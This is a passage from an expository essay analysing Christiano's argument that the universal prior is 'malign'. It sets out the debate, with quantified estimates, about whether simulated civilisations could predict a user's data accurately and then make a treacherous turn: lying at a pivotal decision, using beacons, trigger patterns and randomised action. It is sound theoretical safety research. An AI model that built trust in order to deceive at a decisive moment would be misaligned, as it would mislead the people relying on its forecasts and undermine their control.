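
Xu also makes a rough estimate of how many bits the manipulators' program would need, using Conway's Game of Life as their world. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that are each either on or off. At each tick, a cell comes on if exactly three of its neighbours are on, stays on if two or three are, and is otherwise off. Programmers who compete to write short code have got these rules down to 6, 32, 39 or 96 bytes, depending on the language. (A byte is eight bits.)

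The program also needs a starting pattern. Xu guesses that some pattern in an eight-by-eight box would eventually lead to intelligent life. The box has 64 cells, so the pattern takes 8 bytes. Finally, the program needs an output channel, such as "read this cell every N ticks" for some huge N. This might take only 2 bytes, because some huge numbers have very short descriptions. With the 6-byte version of the rules, the total is 16 bytes, or 128 bits. Xu gives a range of 10 to 1,000 bytes.

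The starting pattern is the most doubtful part. Xu refers to a ten-cell pattern that grows forever and a twelve-cell pattern, in a variant of the game, that copies itself. Neither is close to a civilisation, and neither shows how large a pattern would have to be to produce one. The choice of language matters too, since the same rules take 720 more bits for a user whose machine suits the 96-byte version. Xu uses the shortest version because manipulators would concentrate on users whose machines make the manipulators' own world simple.

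The programs' weights differ far more than their lengths in bytes. A 10-byte program has a weight of 2^−80, while a 1,000-byte program has a weight of 2^−8000. The estimate makes it plausible that a world with intelligent life could have a short program, but it doesn't establish whether the manipulators' program would be longer or shorter than an intended model of about 500 bits.

### Must a deceiver be longer than an honest predictor?

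In a 2018 discussion of Christiano's argument, a sceptic objected that a manipulative program must do everything an honest one does and more, because it has to predict the user's world well in order to manipulate it. A program that only predicts should therefore always be shorter and have more weight.

Christiano pointed out that a short program can run a long one. The sceptic answered that this wouldn't help the manipulators. Suppose a short program generates and runs a longer program that predicts the user's world, then inserts the manipulators' false prediction in a final step. Deleting that step would leave a shorter program that outputs the unaltered predictions. This is a good argument against any program that inserts the false prediction in a separate step.

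A short program can produce something very complicated along the way. For example, a program that simulates the whole universe needs only the laws of physics and a simple starting state, so it could be far shorter than the shortest program for the Earth in 1997. Christiano compared the objection to arguing that the universe's program must be longer because running it includes simulating the Earth in 1997.

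The sceptic still thought that a manipulative program would need extra code. After a million bits of correct predictions, an honest program could carry on as before, while a manipulative one would have to switch to false predictions. But the programs Christiano has in mind have no separate code for this switch. One might be "run this simple cellular automaton and, starting at step T₀, print the cell at location X every T steps". (A cellular automaton is a grid world like the Game of Life.) It contains no instruction about the user, the decision or the lie. The inhabitants of the simulated world choose to predict accurately and then to deceive because that serves their goals, so there is no extra code to delete. The sceptic reread the original post and said it now made sense and had no obvious holes.

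Another reader argued that the program would still have to specify which string the manipulators are targeting. That should take as many bits as specifying the true string, plus the bits needed to specify beings capable of deceit. Christiano replied that the manipulators find a target by searching for users worth misleading, so the program doesn't have to specify one. He said the beings need not add many bits either, since the intended model also has to simulate a world that can support life. The reader agreed that this greatly reduced the number of extra bits.

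These replies show that lying doesn't automatically make a program longer, but not that the manipulators' program is shorter than the honest one. The two programs simulate different worlds and read them in different ways, so we have to compare their lengths directly.

### Finding a channel they can control

The earliest post listed on *Malign Prior Arguments*, LessWrong's index of this debate, is a June 2018 critique by X4vier. One of its objections is that manipulators can't use the simplest output channels. A simple channel in the Game of Life might read one cell, starting at the first tick. By the time beings evolve who could control that cell, the program has already printed a long string that almost certainly contradicts the user's data. Manipulators would therefore need a more complicated channel.

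Christiano replied that the intended model has the same problem, because the user's camera doesn't start recording at the beginning of time either. The program has to find the camera on one planet out of a vast number, follow it as it moves, and decode its sensor. The outcome depends on whether the manipulators' channel is simpler than the camera's, and he found it hard to see how the camera's could be simpler.

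X4vier answered that the argument would then need some reason why manipulators pay less for their channel. The channel accounts for nearly all of the intended model's length, so if manipulators have to pay just as much, they gain little from having a simple world. Christiano's answer was that they can choose their channel. People who build a camera don't think about how easily a program could find it, but a civilisation that understands its own physics can look for the easiest place to read and write its message there. (He also claimed that the manipulators gain from being able to choose their users.)

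Christiano later gave an example in which the laws of physics turned out to be the Game of Life. A data set on a hard drive would then be a complicated arrangement of cells moving across the grid, and a program would need a lot of extra code to locate it and turn it into bits. A civilisation that knew this could arrange for the same data to appear somewhere much easier to read. Christiano thought a camera on an early Earth had some advantages, but that they were tiny. It comes earlier in history and there is less going on around it, so a rule like "find something interesting and read from it" might find the camera more easily.

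I find it plausible that a channel somebody chose because it is easy to read will usually be simpler than a camera nobody designed for that purpose. But the argument doesn't quantify the difference, and it applies only to places the manipulators can control.

A reader also objected that a channel would need a huge number of bits to specify a starting time late enough for life to have evolved and studied the universal prior. Picking out an arbitrary time step from the first 10^100 takes about 332 bits. But the manipulators could use a round number such as 10^(10^100), which is far larger and takes far fewer bits to write down, and a civilisation could prepare for a few such moments.

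The same reader suggested a neater solution, a trigger pattern. The program monitors one place and starts printing only after a particular pattern appears there. If the pattern is very unlikely to occur naturally, the inhabitants can take as long as they like before writing it.

The pattern that starts the printing has to be short to describe but very rare. A random 40-bit pattern would turn up by chance about once in a trillion readings of a noisy cell, so it would probably start the printing long before life evolved. The first million binary digits of π would work much better, because a short program can generate them but the chance of a million random bits matching them is 2^−1,000,000. Manipulators who realised that some programs might wait for the digits of π could write those digits and follow them with the user's data. Mikulik, who wrote the post under discussion, added that the intended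 model needs a starting time too, and that manipulators could use the same method it does.

Xu considers channels that read a cell at every tick, which may be much faster than anyone could simulate the user's world. The manipulators could calculate the results in advance, store them and then send them at full speed. If their physics doesn't let them change any cell that quickly, they would have to use the simplest channel they can control, which would make the program longer.

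A later critic raised a more basic objection, that the inhabitants have no evidence about which output channel is in use. The instructions for printing have no effect on the simulated world, so no experiment could reveal them. For every machine that prints a 1 in some situation, an equally simple machine prints a 0 in the same situation. The critic imagined a machine with 80 output instructions, each either "write 0", "write 1" or "do nothing". The inhabitants could only guess among the 3^80 (about 2^127) possible rules.

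Christiano accepted that the manipulators can't know the rule but denied that they need to. The prior includes programs with all of these rules. Most of these programs print garbage and soon contradict the user's data, but the manipulators need only a small fraction to print what they want. Likewise, only a tiny fraction of the rules happen to read the camera. He argued that because the manipulators are trying to be read and use many methods at once, they should reach a larger fraction of the rules than the camera does by accident.

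This also deals with the symmetry between 0 and 1. If half the rules print the reverse of what the manipulators write, those programs contradict the data almost immediately and the other half keep their weight, so the manipulators lose one bit. The critic's point still matters for the rest of the rule, because a place that looks special to the inhabitants may be no more likely than any other to affect the output, in which case choosing it gains them nothing. Christiano's reply depends on simple places being easier to read in most programs that read anything coherent, which seems likely for grid worlds but less clear for other kinds of machine.

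### A weaker version of the claim

In July 2018, Vlad Mikulik posted a restatement that also appears in *Malign Prior Arguments*. It has one premise and one conclusion:

- Premise: for some strings, it takes fewer bits to specify a program containing a reasoner who decides to output the string than to specify a program that produces it in the intended way.
- Conclusion: most of the prior probability of those strings therefore comes from programs that contain such reasoners.

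Mikulik supports the premise by arguing that programs in the universal prior have no limit on their running time, so a reasoner inside one has time for an enormous search. Specifying a reasoner also takes less information than specifying a very complicated string, and some possible reasoner would probably further its goals by making that string more likely.

The string could be a false continuation of the user's data. Suppose the intended model is 490 bits long and correctly predicts what the camera will show tomorrow. A program that simulates the same world but inserts a faked scene might need another 1,000 bits to describe the scene, for a total of 1,490. If manipulators inside a 600-bit program would write the same false continuation, Mikulik's premise is true of that string, and nearly all of the string's probability comes from the manipulators.

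The user would still be safe, because the intended model is 110 bits shorter than the manipulators' program and so has about 10^33 times as much weight. The forecast would depend almost entirely on the intended model. The manipulators would have greatly increased the probability of a false continuation, but it would still be very small.

Christiano went much further, claiming that manipulators probably make up the largest part of the universal prior, perhaps by far, whenever someone uses it to make a meaningful decision. In the example, this would require their programs to have more combined weight than a 490-bit program. Mikulik found it very plausible that manipulators affect some strings, but doubted that they affect most strings or quite dominate the prior.

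Neither version has been formally proved. In the discussion of Cole Wyeth's *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025), one reader remained unconvinced partly because the scenario could fail in many ways if someone tried to formalise it. That doubt is reasonable for Christiano's claim but has less force against Mikulik's, which requires only that the detour be shorter for some strings.

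### Why the error bound gives no protection

Solomonoff's theorem doesn't rule out this kind of manipulation, even though it guarantees that the forecasts converge on the true probabilities. Lang points out that they converge even if an adversary has chosen the true process to make prediction as hard as possible. The manipulators, however, live inside one of the competing hypotheses and don't choose the true process. Until the treacherous turn, they help the forecasts converge by predicting accurately.

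The theorem allows a total expected squared error of about 173 for a true process of 500 bits. A completely confident forecast of the wrong bit has a squared error of 1. The manipulators can therefore predict perfectly for a trillion bits, lie once and stay well within the bound.

The bound limits how many times manipulators can lie. In the example with programs of 490 and 500 bits, the lie makes the rule give the true bit a probability of about one in a thousand, which uses up about ten of the 500 bits of total surprise that the bound allows. The manipulators' program then drops out. Other civilisations might lie later, but each lie uses up more of the 500 bits, so a user who survived them all would end up with honest forecasts. The bound does little to protect the user if the first lie leads them to hand over control.

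Solomonoff concluded from the finite total that the errors on individual bits must shrink faster than 1/n, where n is the number of bits seen so far. This is true if the errors shrink steadily. But a finite total also allows long runs of almost perfect forecasts with an occasional large error, and a treacherous turn would produce that pattern.

If fifty ordinary but confident mistakes fell at random among a trillion bits, the chance of one landing on a particular important bit would be one in 20 billion. Manipulators choose which bit to get wrong, so the user can't rely on those odds.

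Hutter also bounds the losses from acting on the forecasts, which seem closer to what a user cares about. Each decision has a loss between 0 and 1. If someone who knew the true process would lose nothing, a user of the universal prior loses at most 2 ln(1/w) in total, where w is the prior's weight on the true process. For a weight of 2^−500, the bound is about 693.

The worst possible outcome has to count as 1 for all decisions to fit on this scale. If that outcome is a civilisation permanently losing control of its future, then getting wet because of a bad weather forecast counts as almost nothing, and the bound allows 693 outcomes of the worst kind.

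## Do the manipulators outweigh the honest hypotheses?

A manipulative program only matters if it has enough weight compared with the honest ones, and that depends on the difference in their lengths. The intended model has to specify:

- the laws and starting state of the user's world
- a way to find the camera in that world and decode its readings.

The manipulators' program has to specify:

- the laws and starting state of their world
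- an output channel that they can control
- enough extra bits to cover the chance that the inhabitants attempt the manipulation (if one civilisation in a thousand does, that costs ten bits)
- enough extra bits to cover the chance that they pick this user's data out of everyone worth misleading.

The two worlds may take about the same number of bits to describe, since both have to support life. The comparison then depends on whether the camera takes more bits to specify than the last three items combined.

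In the earlier invented example, the user's world took 300 bits and the camera 190. Suppose the manipulators' world also takes 300 bits, their channel takes 60, one civilisation in a thousand tries (10 bits), and there are a million users worth misleading (20 bits). Their program is then 390 bits long and the intended model 490, which favours the manipulators by about 10^30 to 1. If the camera takes only 80 bits, the intended model is 380 bits long and has about a thousand times the weight of the manipulators' program. Nobody has measured any of these quantities, so the debate has mostly been about which of them should be large.

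The pseudonymous LessWrong writer interstice guessed that specifying the user's place in the world probably takes more than 10,000 bits, compared with a few hundred for the laws. Some of those bits pick out one quantum history from many. The manipulators also need at least some of these bits, because they have to guess how chance events turned out.

### The anthropic update

Christiano expects the manipulators to win mainly because of what he calls the anthropic update. They can limit themselves to strings that someone is using to make an important decision, with a prior that favours the manipulators' world, instead of considering every string that some camera somewhere might record.

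If one string in a quadrillion is worth influencing, choosing only among those strings saves about 50 bits, because 2^50 is about a quadrillion. For example, suppose a universe contains 10^24 data sources that are equally hard to describe. Picking out one takes about 80 bits. If only one in a quadrillion feeds an important decision, a billion are left, and picking out one of those takes about 30 bits.

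The intended model gets no such advantage. Christiano pointed out that a robot's camera is just as hard to locate as whatever is around it, even though the camera may matter far more.

He also gave a more general argument. Let q be the distribution of data that users feed into the prior when making important decisions. Averaged over those users, no other distribution can predict the data better than q. So if the manipulators write samples from q, the data will on average shift weight from their competitors to them.

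Suppose it takes C bits to specify a civilisation that writes samples from q, a distribution over users' data. To match a particular user's data, the manipulators need C bits plus the bits that pick this user out from the others in q. The honest programs for all these users have a total weight of at most one, so on average they can't be shorter than the number of bits needed to pick out a user. The manipulators are therefore at most C bits behind on average. If the honest programs spread their weight over a quadrillion times as many strings as the ones that matter, the manipulators are about 50 − C bits ahead.

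Christiano thought that the manipulators' starting weight could plausibly be more than one in a million or one in a billion, once the prior is restricted to programs that do anything interesting. That would make C about 20 or 30 bits. With C at 30 and a saving of 50 bits, the manipulators would be 20 bits ahead, or about a million to one. But this is an average over users, and someone whose camera was very easy to describe could still be safe.

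### How many people use the prior?

In a 2022 post in *Malign Prior Arguments*, Charlie Steiner started from the intuition that there are too few simple worlds to manipulate all the complicated ones. After trying to estimate the lengths, Steiner was about 85% confident that the prior is malign.

A person who receives 10 million bits per second through the senses for 80 years accumulates about 10^16 bits of experience. An honest hypothesis can explain those bits by simulating the whole universe, whose laws might take only a few hundred bits to write down. Describing the Earth directly would take far more bits than the experience itself, around 10^51, because the Earth has about that many electrons. Besides the laws, the program has to describe the kind of observer (under a few thousand bits for a simple computer, or around 10^8 for a human, judging by functional DNA) and pick out this observer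 from all the similar ones in the universe.

The manipulators' program needs a universe with unlimited computing power, some obvious places to read from, and a code that picks out the user. Steiner judged that this universe probably takes about as many bits to specify as the honest program's, and that the manipulators have a small advantage in reading out the data. If so, most of the difference in length comes from the codes. The honest program has to pick the user out from everyone similar, while the manipulators' program has to pick the user out from everyone who uses the prior.

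The manipulators' advantage therefore depends on how rare users of the prior are. If there are 10^30 similar observers across all quantum histories and a million of them consult the prior, the manipulators save about 80 bits. If all of them consult it, the manipulators save nothing and the honest program probably outweighs theirs. The person in most danger is the first in their universe to use the prior for a decision with enormous consequences, especially if they have never heard of this argument.

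One reader doubted that the manipulators' universe could be so simple, since simulating other universes takes a vast amount of computation and a universe that allows it might need a long description. Steiner pointed out that a short program can run every other program. It runs the first program for one step, then the first two for one step each, then the first three, and so on, so each program eventually runs for any given number of steps. The reader replied that this is extremely slow, and that all the computation has to happen before the output channel reads the answer. That is a fair point, though a channel that waits for a rare trigger pattern would help.

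Steiner still thinks the effect is mostly a curiosity, because nobody has a device that can evaluate the universal prior. Practical approximations leave out programs they can't run, and it would be very hard to work out what the manipulators write without running their world.

### A direct program with no inhabitants

A reader of Mikulik's restatement suggested that important data should be important for a simple reason, and that this reason should give a short description of the data without any manipulators. The AI researcher Michael Cohen turned a similar idea into a specific honest hypothesis that competes with the manipulators. Christiano wrote his retelling of the argument in reply to Cohen's critique, and the discussion that followed is the most detailed attempt to quantify the argument.

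Cohen's first objection, about output channels, was that inhabitants can't learn how their world is read. At most, if they assume that someone is running their world to predict some data, they can infer that its output has matched the data so far. Cohen thought the sensible response would be to carry on as normal, since a deliberately false prediction would end the simulation. Christiano answered that nobody runs all these programs, that the user only reasons about them, and that the channels he had in mind haven't started producing output yet.

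Cohen later conceded that inhabitants have a little control over their world's output. The output should be fairly simple to describe given the world itself, so writing a particular 1,000-bit string somewhere in the world makes the output more likely to contain that string. But Cohen thought this control was much too imprecise to be useful.

The second objection, which applies however much the inhabitants know, is that a program could make the anthropic update directly. It would search possible worlds for data that feed important decisions, then print those data with the same probabilities that the manipulators aim for. This program contains no civilisation that has to evolve, guess a channel or decide to get involved, and it never falsifies the data. It also saves the same 50 bits as the manipulators. Both then need the same number of bits to pick out one user's camera from the important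 ones, so those bits cancel in the comparison.

If Cohen is right, comparing the manipulators with the intended model is a mistake. The manipulators could far outweigh the intended model and still have almost no influence, because the direct program would have nearly all the weight.

Christiano had anticipated such a competitor in his original post. He argued that it would have to describe the universal prior in the prior's own language, and that even a simple interpreter of this kind is far more complicated than the simplest universes. Cohen replied that civilisations face a similar overhead. Any world where advanced life evolves must also be able to support general computation, so worlds where simple computations arise on their own should be at least as common as worlds where life does.

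Cohen then estimated the penalty for each step. Each range is a 50% interval for the point estimate Cohen would reach after an hour of working on the question alone.

| What the program has to specify | Point estimate (bits) | Range (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulators emerge | 18 | 10–50 |
| The output has not yet begun | 18 | 10–30 |
| They guess well about an output they can control | 40 | 18–150 |
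| They decide to write samples of important data | 15 | 8–35 |
| They decide to make a treacherous turn | 5 | 1–12 |
| **Manipulators, total** | **96** | |
| **Direct program** | **30** | **18–100** |

The manipulators' program is 66 bits longer, so the odds are about 7 × 10^19 to 1 in favour of the direct program. The manipulators could still outweigh it on these figures, because the low ends of their ranges add up to 47 bits, less than the 100 bits at the top of the direct program's range. But Cohen said that the ranges are fairly correlated. If every estimate is at its low end, the direct program is still 29 bits shorter, and if every estimate is at its high end, it is 177 bits shorter.

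The five bits for the treacherous turn reflect Cohen's expectation that, in 31 out of 32 cases, a civilisation that tried to control its output would be trying to keep its own world running, and so would never lie on purpose. On that figure, even if civilisations that try to control their output had all the weight, the user's forecast would give a lie only about a 3% chance. Christiano thought the last two steps should be combined, since a civilisation that wanted to influence users would presumably do both. He also noted that together they come to 20 bits, which means only about one civilisation in a million makes the attempt. He called that surprisingly low but not totally indefensible.

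### Searching for beacons

Christiano mainly replied that Cohen had overestimated the complexity of the manipulators' channel, since they can write to many places and choose ones that are easy to read. For example, some output rules might read the highest-energy events in the universe, which a civilisation could control. He challenged Cohen to find a plausible rule for reading the camera that Christiano couldn't beat with a simpler rule for reading something a civilisation controls.

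Christiano then applied the same reasoning to the direct program. If a program can search possible worlds for important decisions, another can search them for beacons, which are patterns that a civilisation could create for a program to read. It might look for the most common sequence, or the strangest one by some measure. That search would replace the first three rows of the table and most of the fourth. He thought it extremely likely that some such pattern is easier to specify than "a prediction that would be valuable to influence".

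Cohen agreed that this would save a lot and lowered the estimate for the third row from 40 bits to 25, with a range of 15 to 60. That reduces the manipulators' total to 81 bits, but they are still 51 bits behind, so the odds are about 2 × 10^15 to 1 against them.

But Cohen doubted that searching for beacons is much simpler than searching for important decisions. The program has to recognise patterns that seem deliberate, and the worlds with important decisions are plausibly the worlds with beings who make such patterns. If there are several beacons, the program also needs a rule for combining or choosing between them, and another for turning a physical pattern into bits. Nor is a narrower category always harder to describe. "Prime numbers" is probably simpler to specify than "numbers with fewer than six factors", although every prime is in the second group.

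Cohen's very preliminary guess was that the two searches are within 8 to 15 bits of each other, a factor of about 250 to 33,000. The exchange ended with Cohen asking why Christiano thought the search for beacons was so much simpler.

In a few messages the gap had shrunk from 66 bits to perhaps 15 or less, and Cohen's last guess left open which search is shorter. These numbers can't settle the question, since a single change in how to describe the program moves them by dozens of bits. But they make the disagreement much more specific. It is now about whether "important prediction" or "deliberate signal" is the simpler idea in the language of the user's machine.

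The two also agreed that the outcome is close to all or nothing. The manipulators control every important prediction if their channels have more weight than the direct program, and at most a tiny fraction if they have less. Choosing fewer targets doesn't change this. A civilisation that concentrates on 1% of the important users gains about seven bits on each, but any given user is then 99% likely to be left alone. If different civilisations choose different targets, only 1% of them choose any given user, which cancels the seven-bit gain.

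### Acting only some of the time

Christiano argues that the attempt would take few resources in expectation, because a civilisation could decide at random whether to make it. If it went ahead with a probability of 1% and otherwise used its resources for other things, the expected resources used on the attempt would fall by a factor of 100, while its weight in the prior would fall by only about seven bits.

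Cohen objected that the benefit falls too. If $100 is too much for a pair of shoes, buying them with a 1% chance lowers the expected cost to $1, but the buyer has only a 1% chance of getting the shoes.

Christiano replied that influence isn't proportional to weight. Suppose the manipulators have 1,000 times as much weight as the intended model, which gives them 99.9% of the forecast. If they act only half the time, the odds drop to 500 to 1 and they still have 99.8%. If they act 1% of the time, the odds are 10 to 1 and they have about 91%, so they lose less than a tenth of their influence while cutting their effort by 99%. This makes it harder to defend the intended model by arguing that manipulators wouldn't bother. If they are X bits ahead, that argument has to show that they wouldn't act even in one case out of 2^X.

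This reply works only if the manipulators start well ahead of the direct program. On Cohen's figures they start behind it, so their influence is roughly proportional to their weight and the comparison with the shoes is right. The reply also fails if many civilisations want the same user to believe different things, since each then gains by acting more often. Christiano expects such civilisations to strike bargains early in their histories to avoid wasting resources on the competition.

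### Which version of the prior?

The direct program may also need extra bits to specify which version of "the universal prior" it should search for important uses of, because users don't all measure program length on the same machine.

The manipulators' program doesn't have to include this information, because the manipulators already look only for users whose machines make the manipulators' world simple. In his retelling, Christiano supposed that perhaps one civilisation in a million uses something equivalent to Turing machines. Specifying that choice would then take about 20 bits, which the direct program has to include.

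In a January 2020 post that *Malign Prior Arguments* also lists, interstice called this saving the lexical update and argued that it disappears. Suppose the manipulators use one machine, U, to decide which users matter, but live in a world that is simple on another, U′. They would naturally care more about programs that are short on U′, so specifying manipulators who care about U would take extra bits, which on average would cancel the saving.

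Christiano replied that he couldn't see any program whose behaviour depended on a "real" machine U. After working through the reply, interstice agreed that the lexical update is real. Suppose there is a short program Q that takes two machines and lists the places where someone uses the second as a prior, weighted by how much they affect short programs on the first. Write K for description length on U′. The costs that matter are then:

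direct program: K(U) + K(U′) + K(this user, given the list)

manipulators: K(U) + K(this user, given the list).

The direct program has to supply both machines, U and U′, to Q. The manipulators also need K(U) bits to have the right interests, but their world already has a short program on U′, so they save the K(U′) bits that the direct program needs to describe U′.

Cohen thought the direct program could also be built on the right version of the prior without much complication. But the estimate of 30 bits seems low, because it has to cover a description of the user's machine as well as the idea of an important decision. If describing the machine takes another 20 bits, the revised gap falls from 51 bits to 31, and if it takes another 100, the manipulators win by 49. The lexical update could therefore decide the comparison, and its size depends on how compactly a language can describe itself.

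### A trillion copies of the user

Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory, gave a version of the argument in which the manipulators don't need to write to a special channel. Cole Wyeth quotes it in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, where the user's world is called Predictoria and the manipulators' world Adversaria.

Wei Dai assumes for simplicity that both worlds are deterministic and have the same laws of physics, P, with different starting conditions. The people of Adversaria have colonised their universe and build a trillion physical reconstructions of Predictoria, each with hidden nanobots that can interfere with crucial events. The shortest programs for the real planet and for one of the copies have these lengths:

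real planet: K(P) + K(Predictoria's starting conditions, given P) + K(pointer to the planet)

one copy: K(P) + K(Adversaria's starting conditions, given P) + K(pointer to the copy).

Adversaria's technology and plans add no bits to the second line because they develop from its starting conditions. If the two sets of starting conditions take about the same number of bits, and so do the two pointers, each copy has about as much weight as the original. Together, the trillion copies outweigh the original by a trillion to one, as if the manipulators' program were 40 bits shorter.

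This avoids Cohen's first objection. Each copy contains its own camera, so a rule that finds the camera in the real Predictoria can also find the one in a copy, and nobody in Adversaria needs to know the rule.

The simulators also don't run out of copies, because after interfering with one they can stop it and use the resources for a new copy that starts from an untouched Predictoria. Wei Dai concluded that the copies keep their advantage over the original as observations accumulate. He assumes that civilisations at Predictoria's stage fairly often become like Adversaria, though the number of copies could make up for many civilisations that don't.

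The number of copies may matter less than this suggests. In the comments, Wyeth denied that a civilisation gets a trillion times more weight by running a trillion simulations than by running one. Whether it does depends on how the pointer works. If the pointer gives coordinates in an enormous universe, each copy takes about as many bits to specify as any other place, so a trillion copies do have a trillion times the weight. But if the first simulation is easy to describe, perhaps because it is the largest object in Adversaria, specifying which of a trillion further copies to read takes about 40 extra bits, which cancel the gain from having so many.

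### Adversaria's physics against a pointer to our planet

When the two worlds have different laws, the manipulators' program has to include Adversaria's physics and something that leads to Predictoria's physics. Wyeth reduces the question to whether Adversaria's physics takes more bits to specify than a pointer to the particular planet and predictor in Predictoria.

Adversaria's simulations also have to pick out the right planet, which is why Wyeth had previously rejected Christiano's argument. But Adversaria would simulate only decision makers, and that restriction already provides most of the information needed to locate the planet. An honest hypothesis has to rule out observations from inside a star or a random cloud of dust. Even on an inhabited planet, it has to specify that the sensors belong to a robot or are attached to a brain.

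Wyeth was unsure whether describing intelligent life takes more bits than describing Adversaria's physics, but argued that it can't take many more. Intelligent life spreads throughout Adversaria, so once the physics is described, describing intelligence takes few extra bits. An honest program could therefore include the same physics, use it only to define intelligent life, and then look for intelligent life in Predictoria. It would be at most a little longer than the manipulators' program.

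This limits the manipulators' advantage much as Cohen's direct program does, but the limit covers only the part of the pointer that finds intelligent life. An honest program may still need many bits to find the rare people who make important decisions with a particular version of the universal prior.

Manipulation also becomes harder to sustain over time. A hypothesis in which Adversaria interferes has to specify when, so the moment of interference needs a short description. Only about two million moments can have descriptions of 20 bits or less. That is at most one in about half a million of the first trillion moments, and the fraction keeps falling as more moments pass. Surprises at pivotal moments must therefore become rare, and Predictoria should eventually learn that it isn't in this kind of simulation.

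The earlier limit on total surprise suggests how long this might take. Suppose the intended model is 500 bits long, and at each important moment the forecast gives interference a 10% chance, but none happens. Each such moment uses up about 0.15 bits of surprise, so there can be at most about 3,300 of them. A civilisation might have to make thousands of important decisions under a serious threat of interference before the fear wore off. Wyeth likewise thinks that fear of Adversaria could influence Predictoria for many years, because the description length of a moment grows so slowly with time.

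Wyeth also lists what Adversaria has to be like for the argument to work:

- Its physics must be simple.
- Intelligent life must evolve there. If the program had to describe intelligence directly, it would be simpler to use that description to point at the predictor in Predictoria.
- Life probably has to evolve fairly quickly, because a pointer to a very late time may be too long.
- Its inhabitants must care a great deal about influencing worlds they can never reach.
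- They need a lot of computing power that they can actually use.
- They may have to coordinate with other civilisations that are attempting the same thing.

A trigger pattern would deal with the third demand for manipulators who write to a channel, but it would less clearly help a program find one simulated planet. Some demands take more bits than others, and some may take only a few because Christiano's argument needs just a small fraction of civilisations to meet them. Wyeth concludes that the argument has no obvious logical flaw, but that Adversaria doesn't start with drastically more weight than the alternatives and that it loses weight over time.

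Predictoria must also be computable and preferably simple, since otherwise Adversaria would need to run far more simulations to include it. And each world has to be able to work out enough about the other, which is difficult because no computer can calculate the prior that connects them.

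## Can beings in a computable world foresee how an uncomputable prior is used?

The manipulators live inside a computer program, so they can work out only what a computer could. Yet in Christiano's argument they search other worlds for people who use the universal prior, which no computer can calculate. In 2024 the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist argued that this is a problem for the manipulators whether the worlds they search are computable or not.

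If the users have the true prior, their world does things no computer can do, so no program can simulate it. The manipulators still affect the prior, because their own program is part of it. But they can't find out what the users will see, or which lies would serve their own goals.

If a program can simulate the users' world, the users don't have the true prior and must be using some computable substitute. The manipulators can then study the users closely, but the argument doesn't show that anything the manipulators do would affect the substitute.

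One reader replied that a computer can approximate the prior more and more closely, and that a randomised program can print strings with the probabilities the prior gives them. But nobody can tell how close the approximation is at any moment, so nostalgebraist doubted that it would help someone who has to decide by a deadline. The reader mostly agreed, and added that random samples don't solve the problem because a user can't turn them into forecasts, which are conditional probabilities.

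### A world that simulates itself falls behind

The manipulators can influence a substitute only if it runs their program. nostalgebraist pointed out that this creates a loop:

1. A program runs the manipulators' world.
2. In one part of that world, the manipulators simulate the user's world.
3. In one part of the user's world, a machine runs the substitute, which runs a great many programs.
4. One of those is the program from step 1, which contains the whole arrangement again.

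Each level also has to compute things the next one doesn't need, such as distant galaxies and all the other programs. If each of the three worlds or machines spends a thousandth of its computation on the next, the copy in step 4 advances one step for every billion steps of the original.

Suppose the substitute reads the output channel at step 10^30 of the manipulators' program. The manipulators can't watch this happen in their simulation until step 10^39 of their own world, when it is too late to change what they wrote at step 10^30. A faster computer shortens the delay but can't remove it, because the simulation is only one part of the world that contains it.

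The beings might avoid the delay by reasoning ahead instead of simulating. nostalgebraist granted that this could work for finding the channel, since a user who has read a channel once will probably read it again, but thought that choosing what to write would be much harder. That would require forecasting the user's world over an extremely long time.

The manipulators may not need to simulate the copy in step 4. Until the treacherous turn, they plan to predict the camera correctly, so they can assume that the copy does too. They would still have to estimate what all the other programs predict, including any that contain rival manipulators.

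### Which side has more computing power?

Another reader defended Christiano's argument with a simple case. Suppose a short program simulates our universe, which has a centre that people can reach by rocket. They leave a plaque there recommending a cartoon. Anyone elsewhere who runs the program and asks what is at the centre at step 10^1000 will read the recommendation. The people who left the plaque have influenced the answer without knowing anything about who asked.

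This works only if the user can run the program for long enough. Suppose the manipulators write their message at step 10^100. A user who stops every program after 10^60 steps never reaches the message, so it has no effect. A user who can run 10^120 steps does reach it, but that user's world is probably too big for the manipulators to have fully simulated by the time they write. Simulation alone would therefore work only if each side had more computing power than the other.

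The manipulators also need to know more than the people with the plaque, because they have to match a particular camera's data before they lie. So they need a way to understand the user's world that takes much less computation than simulating it.

nostalgebraist had a further reason to think that a realistic substitute would ignore them. The manipulators expect people to adopt the substitute because it works well in practice, and a practical method can't wait for a program to simulate a universe before it prints anything. It would probably favour fast programs, as the so-called speed priors do. For example, if a program loses one bit for each doubling of its running time, 10^100 steps cost it about 332 bits. In the earlier example, the manipulators' program was only 100 bits shorter than the intended model.

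But an intended model that runs the whole universe from its beginning would lose a similar number of bits. The penalty mainly helps programs that predict the camera by shortcuts. A defender of Christiano's argument also argued that not every method of prediction favours fast programs, since physicists accept theories whose exact consequences take enormous computation to work out.

### Understanding a search without repeating it

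A more general objection underlies both. The prior searches through a collection of programs, and the manipulators are inside one of them. nostalgebraist argued that if they could foresee the result of the whole search, the search would be unnecessary, because one could ask them instead. The scheme therefore requires that understanding the prior well enough to influence it take less computing power than using it.

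The same defender thought such gaps are common. Suppose a government recruits ten experts to advise it on a decision. One of them can guess how the government will decide whom to trust and where the other nine are weak, and use those guesses to gain influence. The expert doesn't need to clone the government and the other nine experts to do this.

Another participant objected that the other nine can do the same, so an expert who wants to steer the outcome has to predict nine people who are trying to do so too. The defender answered that this is an ordinary game in which everyone moves at once, and people can play such games well even though each has to think about the others' thinking.

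A third participant suggested how players might skip much of that thinking. In the participant's example, several people each get different facts about a pyramid, such as its height or the areas of its faces, and have to find its volume. Anyone who is good at geometry and knows what kind of facts each person has can work out who will find the exact answer and who can only give a range. They don't need to model anybody's mind, but they have to assume that everyone is perfectly skilled. The participant's extension of this idea to deceivers in other worlds was admittedly speculative.

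The panel shows that influence doesn't always require a full simulation. But the experts already know a lot about the government and one another, while the manipulators would have to work out from first principles who the users are and what their cameras record.

### When a small error changes the outcome

Christiano's defenders can also say that the argument is about an idealisation. Computer scientists learn a lot about real programs by calculating their worst-case running time, even though most runs are faster, and then adjust for what the calculation leaves out. Similarly, one could work out what would follow if the manipulators approximated the prior very well, and then correct for the errors this assumption introduces.

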